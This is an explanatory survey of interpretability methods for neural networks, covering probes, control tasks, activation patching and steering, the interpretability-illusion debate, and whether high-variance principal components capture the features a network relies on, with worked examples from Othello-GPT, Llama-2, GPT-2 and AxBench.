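An accurate linear probe shows that a feature is readable, but not the direction in which the network stores it. Suppose a network with two units adds (1, 0) to the activations when a text mentions a cat and (1, 1) when the text is happy. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one. But those weights are at 45 degrees to the cat vector. Garg and colleagues prove that the direction that reads a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that stores it.

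### Othello and the choice of label

The best-known dispute about linear and nonlinear probes concerns a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move can flip discs far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves without giving it the rules or the board. After it was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

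Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Its error stayed above 25% on an untrained network, so the probe alone could not explain the low error. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

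Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. They classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. These were the best accuracies at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
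| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe failed on the original labels because a disc's colour is the product of two features. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour is then t × m, where 1 means black and −1 means white. If all four combinations of t and m are equally common, the colour has no correlation with t, m or any weighted sum of them. A linear rule with a well-chosen cut-off could still get three of the four combinations right, but logistic regression or least squares on these two features alone gives both a weight of zero, so the trained probe just guesses the colour.

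A linear probe can still tell which squares are empty. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the discs on the rest would score about 53% + 23.5% = 76.5%. The linear probes scored close to that.

A nonlinear probe can calculate the product itself. For these values, t × m equals |t + m| − 1, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the original nonlinear probe did something like this. The comparison with an untrained network could rule out a probe that reconstructs the whole game, but not one that performs only the last step.

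Nanda reports that researchers disagreed about this beforehand. Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. The result clearly supported Olah's prediction. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly identical accuracies for the new labels, rising from 90.8% to 99.5% through the layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that adding the probe's directions to the activations changed the network's moves as expected.

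The episode makes a failed linear probe harder to interpret. The failure may mean that the information is missing or nonlinear, or that the researcher chose an unnatural label. But a researcher who can keep changing the label until a linear probe succeeds can never be wrong about linear structure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents the squared distance that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

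In Othello, there were independent reasons for the new label. Swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's, and Nanda had noticed neurons that responded to opposite colour patterns on alternate moves. To make claims like this testable, Lee and colleagues recommend fixing the model, layer, feature, set of inputs and acceptable error in advance.

Linear probes may be unable to read some information, whatever labels they are trained on. Lee and colleagues cite work in which researchers could not find a good linear map from one activation vector to the other for some relations that language models have learned well, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. But a linear probe can sometimes read information that has a nonlinear shape. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, but a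 straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding an answer that the network had already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags. If "cat" drew the tag for a verb, every occurrence of "cat" counted as a verb.

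Nothing about grammar can help with the control task. A probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and measured it on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
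| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it could memorise random tags for most words. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had computed them. Hewitt and Liang suggested thinking of probes as craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on the representation it is given.

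This is one reason to keep probes linear. Another is that a linear probe can compute only what a single unit in the next layer could compute before its nonlinear step. Alain and Bengio also favoured linear probes because fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, as it can with a multilayer probe.

Linear probes are not always the most accurate. In a task that required finding the word each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe, which uses a single weight matrix to compare two words, reached 89.0%. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7, meaning it learned the random rule slightly better than the grammar. After Hewitt and Liang adjusted both kinds of probe for selectivity, the best nonlinear one was still 1.8 points ahead. They concluded that some of ELMo's information about syntax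 was not available to a bilinear probe.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech. Control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe. The same kind of probe scored 71.2% on the control task with the first layer and 65.2% with the second.

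*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a different kind of probe. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested it was the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the task rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe and the activations together can encode the labels. This measure directly includes the probe's complexity, and the paper reports that it needs less tuning than selectivity.

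High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorising arbitrary labels. The probe may still have read something correlated with the target property, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself. For example, if the true statements in a dataset are usually shorter than the false ones, a probe that reads only sentence length will predict truth well and random labels badly. Its selectivity will be high even if the network represents nothing about truth.

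A control task can detect a shortcut of this kind only if the researcher has thought of it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested for one such shortcut. Its probes predict whether activations from a particular point in a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task when the researchers copy them into another run. Activations from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore gave all activations from the same position the same random label in one control, and shuffled the real labels within each position in another. Against the second control, all 50 probes in the main results had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 in AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone could not explain their success.

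Control labels, however they are chosen, cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Lee and colleagues treat use by the network as a separate claim, which only an intervention can test.

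## The case for testing directions by changing the activations

Researchers who hold the third view argue that plots and probes describe the activations, and that only an intervention shows what the network does with them. In the worked example, the activations were the same whichever unit the next layer read. A better plot or probe cannot show which unit that is, because the information is in the later weights.

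### Four kinds of intervention

For a direction v of length 1, ablation replaces an activation vector a with a − (v·a)v, which sets the value along v to zero. Some researchers instead set this value to its average over a dataset.

In the worked example of true and false statements, suppose the next layer classifies a statement as true whenever the second unit is positive. Ablating the first principal component removes 99% of the variance but lowers the layer's accuracy only from 99.99997% to 99.9995%. Ablating the second component removes 1% of the variance and lowers the accuracy to 54%. If the next layer did not use either unit, neither ablation would change its output.

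A network may use a direction even if ablating it has no effect. Other components sometimes take over when one stops working, and a newly trained probe may still detect the property from the remaining directions.

Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt, stores the activation of one component, and inserts it while the network processes the Colosseum prompt. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. To patch only one direction v from input A into input B, the researcher computes

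patched activation = a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B)v,

which copies the value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

Patching along a direction v always uses a value that some real input produced, whereas steering adds any chosen multiple of v and can push the activations further than any input would.

All three methods need to be given a direction. Distributed alignment search finds one by testing its causal effect. It starts with an arbitrary direction, patches activations along it between pairs of inputs, and measures how closely the output matches what it would be if the chosen property had changed. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction to improve the match. The search doesn't depend on how much the activations vary along the direction, or on any assumption about how the network computes its answer.

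### Structure that later layers ignore

Some critics argue that analysing one layer in isolation tends to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Suppose a network receives two numbers whose plotted values always lie on a complicated curve, but processes them independently. Its activations will contain the curve, and a researcher could easily mistake this fact about the data for something the network has learned to use.

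A network's calculations can also produce structure in its activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of x, where x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. One hidden unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two to get its output. The first principal component is the difference between the two units, which equals x and accounts for 80% of the variance. A linear probe can also read the sign of x perfectly from this difference. But the output depends only on the sum, which accounts for the other 20%, so ablating the first component does not change the output. In a large layer, thousands of such calculations may overlap, and their by-products could look meaningful without affecting the output.

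Activations can also fail to determine what the network's basic features are. If a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, later layers may use colour and shape separately or treat each combination as one feature. The same four activation vectors are compatible with either possibility.

Others reply that a layer's activations are still a sensible place to start, and that researchers can test a candidate feature by removing it or steering with it. The critics say this concedes their point, because the test depends on the network's later computations. They add that the test may not distinguish the feature a network uses from a direction very close to it.

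Another reply is that knowing a network represents "red" and "square" is useful even if the network works with "red square" as a single item. The critics answer that the same defence would justify studying individual units, which describe the activations without loss. The critics constructed their examples, so these show that a description of the activations can mislead, but not how often it does.

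### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

A direction that reads a property perfectly can work poorly for steering. In the earlier two-unit network, a cat adds (1, 0) to the activations and happiness adds (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly.

Now suppose a researcher steers along the probe's weights to make the network treat a neutral text as if it mentioned a cat. Adding (0.5, −0.5) raises the probe's score by 1, just as a real cat would. But

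(0.5, −0.5) = 1 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1),

so the change adds a cat and also removes half a unit of happiness. Adding (1, 0) adds only the cat.

The same distinction holds for the optimal readout w = S⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the class averages and S is the covariance within a class. The covariance between the activations a and the probe's score w·a is Sw = S(S⁻¹d) = d. The activations therefore change along d as the score rises, while w is only the set of weights that best detects the change. Marks and Tegmark describe the same problem for logistic regression, which tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features.

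But the mean difference also includes anything else that differs between the classes. If 80% of the texts about cats are happy but only 20% of the others are, the mean difference is (1.6, 0.6), which is one unit of the cat direction plus 0.6 units of the happiness direction. The probe (1, −1) would still identify the texts about cats perfectly. So the mean difference is the better choice for steering only if the two classes are otherwise well balanced.

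### Truth in Llama-2

Before making the plots for *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which activations to study. They asked Llama-2-13B to judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its residual stream, one token and layer at a time, with the residual stream from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacements at three groups of positions moved the answer towards "TRUE": the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt. They took the activations for their plots and probes from the end of the statement.

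In the plots, directions that separated true from false in one set of statements often, but not always, did so in others. The direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the two were the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. The directions for affirmative statements and their negations were sometimes perpendicular, which later work explains with a second truth-related dimension.

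Marks and Tegmark then tested whether probe directions changed the models' answers. They trained each probe on one group of statements and used its direction on different ones, about the meanings of Spanish words. For each statement, they measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Their score is

effect = (change caused by steering false statements) / (normal gap between true and false statements).

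A score of 0 means that steering had no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labeled false statements as true with as much confidence as it normally labels true ones.

| Training statements | Logistic regression, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
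| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean-difference direction was much better at changing the smaller model's answers. In the larger model, this gap was usually small. When Marks and Tegmark instead steered the larger model to reject true statements, both kinds of direction trained on true and false statements scored at least 0.89.

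Part of the gap may come from differences in steering strength. Each direction was scaled so that adding it would move the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For the mean-difference probe, this gives the full vector d. For logistic regression, it gives the projection of d onto the readout direction, which is shorter than d unless the two directions coincide, and half as long if they are 60 degrees apart. The two interventions therefore differed in strength as well as direction.

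The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the claim that these directions represent truth. Its probes learned only to distinguish text with a likely ending from text with an unlikely one. They classified truth poorly across the other datasets, and did worse than chance on some. But among the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the larger model assigned to the text. A direction for plausibility could therefore change the answers almost as well as a direction for truth.

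Training on cities together with their negations gives better evidence. Truth correlated with probability at 0.85 for the affirmative statements and −0.63 for the negated ones, so much of the difference in plausibility should cancel out. The resulting mean difference had the largest effect in both models.

A language model could also plausibly use the truth of earlier statements to predict later text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of later tokens. The paper reports a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

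### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared directions from all three views. They filled a template for short film reviews with positive or negative adjectives and verbs, recorded the activations at the adjectives, and looked for a direction using five methods. One was k-means, which splits the activations into two clusters without labels.

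In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, most of the directions were similar. The mean-difference direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the logistic regression direction and 0.95 with the first principal component. Distributed alignment search gave a somewhat different direction, whose cosine similarities to the other four were between 0.73 and 0.87.

They then patched along directions found in the same ways in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, and counted how often its prediction flipped between positive and negative. They tested template reviews with new adjectives and also phrases from real film reviews. The table gives each method's result at its best layer:

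| Method | Flipped, template reviews | Flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The first principal component did well here because little except sentiment varied within the template. This is probably also why logistic regression and the mean difference agreed, since logistic regression had little unrelated variation to cancel.

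Distributed alignment search did far better than the other methods on real reviews, but it was the only one that optimised for the effect being measured. When Tigges and colleagues let it use three dimensions instead of one, it flipped only 39.4% of the real reviews. A larger subspace gives the search more freedom, so the drop suggests overfitting to the template. Tigges and colleagues warn about overfitting and include simpler methods, such as logistic regression, as a check.

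Ablation tests a direction by removing it from the activations rather than inserting anything. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the direction found by the search at every token and layer reduced the model's accuracy at classifying real reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of the loss. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model seems to store a summary of the preceding words there.

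A single direction does not account for everything the model represents about sentiment. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could split into more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this question using pairs of texts that describe the same event, one positively and one negatively.

### AxBench

Truth and sentiment are only two properties, and researchers chose them partly because they expected to find them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using two layers of each. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that included it. The researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses from Gemma and used the activations to find a direction for the concept.

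The evaluation tested each direction on detection and steering. Detection was measured by AUROC on new texts, including deliberately difficult ones, such as a text using a relevant word in an unrelated sense. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

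| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. The principal component was much worse than the probe at detection and about equal to it at steering. The choice of steering strength probably doesn't explain these results, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and chose the best one using separate instructions.

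The principal component did much worse here than in the sentiment study. Wu and colleagues computed it from responses that all included the concept but differed in topic, wording and instruction. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, so the top component need not match the concept.

ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Its score suggests that one direction can do both jobs much better than a mean difference. Asking the model to include the concept still worked best. The mean difference scored only 0.239, so it is a weak tool for control, but it could still be a reasonable guide to what the model uses.

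Choosing directions for their detection accuracy did not help with steering. Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. By default, they chose the autoencoder direction whose existing description matched the concept. When they instead picked the direction that best detected the concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later chose and labelled autoencoder directions with a different supervised procedure and came close to LoRA, a finetuning method that scored 0.615 in the original benchmark. The original autoencoder scores may therefore depend as much on how researchers selected the directions as on the autoencoders themselves.

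### Dormant pathways

The main objection to the third view is that an intervention can create an effect that does not exist when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units, with activations

h = (x, 0, x),

and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

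Suppose the input is 1, which gives the activations (1, 0, 1). We patch from a run with input 5, whose activations are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit produces (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose we instead patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an even mixture of the disconnected and dormant units. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so patching adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

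The output is the same as if the input had been 5, even though the third unit still holds 1. Along the mixture, the two runs differed only in the disconnected unit, but patching transferred half of that difference to the dormant second unit, which is 0 for every real input. If we instead copy the first two units in full, the activations become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same mechanism in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone. The model correctly completes them with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information about which name came first to later heads. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

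They nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction for name order in the activations of that MLP's 3,072 hidden units, and then in the residual stream after the layer. They patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

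| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP depended heavily on a disconnected part, which the MLP's output weights multiply by zero. Copying the entire MLP activation, which includes this direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three attention heads known to copy the right name do not read that part.)

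Such false pathways may be common. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect to find such a direction in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They say the directions given that label simply reflect how a network distributes information. Activations naturally vary in disconnected directions, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part.

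They apply the check to the third unit in the small network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the unit fails the check even though it carries the signal.

This calculation leaves the vector shorter than length 1, which the patching formula assumes. After rescaling, the patch gives an output of 5 again, whereas Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 when we treat it the same way, because only the part of each vector along the output weights, (0, 2, 1), remains. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than the correct one. So this check cannot identify the right direction in the small network, although the reason is different from the one given in the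 reply.

Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels in their small network are somewhat artificial. Rotating the axes of its hidden layer can put the misleading direction in the place of the third unit. In a real network, they rely on the boundaries between components, such as attention heads and MLPs, to decide which description is more natural.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the search failed to find anything in GPT-2's MLP. Patching along the direction it returned changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they got about the same rate when they repeated the experiment. They note that a 50% fall in the model's preference for the correct name can be trivial, since a drop in that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 is enough.

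In the actual experiment, unlike that example, the model normally favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the log odds reduces this to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change even though the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size would together reverse the answer.

The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that change a fact the model recalls, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With thousands of adjustable weights, the search could probably have found a direction that produced the desired answer even if that direction had nothing to do with how the model recalls facts.

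The best evidence for a dormant pathway in GPT-2 is that copying the whole MLP activation did not weaken the correct answer. Two real signals in the MLP could instead be cancelling each other, but this would have to happen in many layers to explain why such directions are so easy to find. Each group found a direction for name order in the residual stream that changed most predictions (74.8% in the original study and 70% in the reply). Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because every update at a token passes through the residual stream and no earlier component can bypass the patch. They also recommend checking how a direction produces its effect. Wu and colleagues ask researchers to fit the direction on many examples and test it on new ones.

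## Whether a large share of variance means a feature matters more

Before anyone applied PCA to neural networks, statisticians argued about low-variance principal components in principal component regression, which predicts an outcome from the principal components of a set of measurements instead of the measurements themselves. By the late 1970s, several textbooks and articles advised analysts to drop the components with the least variance. Mosteller and Tukey defended the practice in 1977, arguing that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean".

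*A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives four examples in which components with little variance were useful for prediction. In a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, the most useful of ten components, ranked by variance, was the eighth. The third most useful was the tenth, which held less than 1% of the variance. In a chemical engineering problem, one of the useful components held 0.06%.

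His simplest example was predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport. This height depends on humidity near the ground, and the difference between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) reflects that humidity. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their sum varies far more than their difference. If two variables have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the direction of their difference holds only 0.5% of the total variance. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the last principal component was roughly the difference between the two temperatures. It held 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor.

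Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved a similar result for separating two bell-shaped groups. Components with more variance need not contain more of the distance between the groups, and Chang generated data in which the largest and smallest components contained most of it. How well a single component separates two groups depends on the share of its variance that comes from the gap between them, which is why the second component did so much better than the first in the worked example of true and false statements.

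Variance might be a better guide to importance in a neural network than in weather data. Training shapes a network's activations for its task, and it might give the most variance to the features that matter most for that task.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training small networks to output two features of a string of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1 (their sum modulo 2). The remaining inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and each had its own output. After training, the networks computed both perfectly on new examples.

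Lampinen and colleagues then looked at the last hidden layer, where each output takes a weighted sum of 64 activations. They predicted the activations from the value of each feature and measured how much of the total variance this accounted for. In a follow-up, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the figures at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. For a feature that is 0 and 1 equally often,

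share of variance = (distance between the two class averages)² / (4 × total variance),

so a tenfold difference in variance means that the averages for the easy feature are about 3.2 times as far apart.

On the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly, and the hard feature had no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, one network's output was still always correct for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

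The hard feature was harder to find when networks were trained on more easy features. In plots, it appeared on the third component with one easy feature, the fourth with two, the fifth with three, and the sixth with four. A network that computes hundreds of features could therefore have important ones on components far past those a plot can show.

The networks used both features. Lampinen and colleagues could flip a network's answer for either feature on every test example by steering along that feature's mean-difference direction. This didn't change its answers for the other feature, except when they pushed extremely far along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller push, as its smaller variance would suggest.

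Lampinen and colleagues accept that whether the features are equally important depends on which parts of the computation count, and they count only what happens after the network has computed a feature. The hard feature takes more work to compute, so counting that work would presumably make it more important, yet it still has a tenth of the variance.

Other methods that depend on variance were misleading too. Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists often use to compare brains with networks, checks whether two systems place the same pairs of inputs close together or far apart. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features even looked more like networks trained on easy features than like each other.

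### Why the easy feature has more variance

The easy feature has more variance partly because the network learns it first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still had more. In ordinary training, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

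A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it can check for "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately, and see whether either holds. Both methods give the same answer, but their intermediate steps leave different patterns in the activations. Measuring only the final answer misses much of the variance these steps produce.

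To include every such pattern, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance the 16 possible combinations of the hard feature's four inputs explained together. The gap remained large when networks had learned both features at once, but disappeared when they had learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. Learning order and the variety of encodings therefore explain most of the gap together, though neither explains it alone.

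The variance a feature explains also depends on how common the feature is. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks output both with perfect accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates during training and so are learned earlier. But some of the difference is arithmetic, because a feature that is present with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 50% and 0.09 for p = 10%. If the distance between examples with and without the feature were the same for both features, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance.

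In transformers that reported several features one after another, the features reported earlier tended to explain more variance just before the output. Features with more possible values also tended to explain more. For example, the identity of a sentence's subject noun explained far more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural.

The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour, which a single pixel can reveal, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, shape accounted for the most, even though the networks learned colour first and shape last. This reversal did not hold when the images contained two additional objects and each question had only two possible answers. Colour and texture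 then accounted for more variance than shape in ResNets.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced another exception. With moderate dropout and the common optimiser Adam, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one in the small networks. The easy feature had still dominated earlier in training, when the networks could already output the hard feature quite accurately. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature dominated throughout. Transformers on more complex tasks showed much the same biases with or without dropout.

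These exceptions make the bias hard to correct. A researcher cannot correct it by multiplying the variance of complex features by a fixed factor, because even the direction of the bias can change with the architecture, the optimiser and the images.

### Networks reduced to their largest components

If the largest components contained everything important, a network restricted to them should behave like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Its second attention layer does this by comparing a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token.

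Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and found their main directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. They then ran the network with the queries and keys projected onto the first few directions. With only four directions, the network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose nesting patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. On strings nested deeper than any in training, a version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, which the original could handle.

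The large components seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That was enough for familiar strings but not for harder ones.

A larger transformer trained on Java code gave similar results. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, the network's predictions changed more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The effect was greatest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Reducing one head to 16 directions left 75% of these predictions unchanged on Java and as few as 61% on the other languages. This head seems to copy earlier text, which requires precise information about individual tokens. Java code with unusually deep nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help predict the brackets.

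These failures have two plausible explanations. The necessary features may have been present in the training data but varied too little to be among the largest components. Or they may have varied only in the new data, in which case components computed from a broader set of inputs would have included them. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct, though the results for easy and hard features make the first more credible. In either case, a projection can reproduce nearly all of a network's behaviour on familiar data and still omit features the network relies on for other data.

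### Large variance with little relation to content

In language models, the largest components may have little to do with what a text means. Some units, called outlier dimensions, have extreme values for most inputs. Massive activations are even more extreme, sometimes around 1,000 times the average, but they occur only at a few tokens, such as the first one or a punctuation mark.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five units determined most of the measured similarity between tokens. Removing a single unit often completely changed which tokens looked alike, but the models' behaviour depended little on these units. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked outlier dimensions in the language models BERT and RoBERTa to how often each token occurs in the training data.

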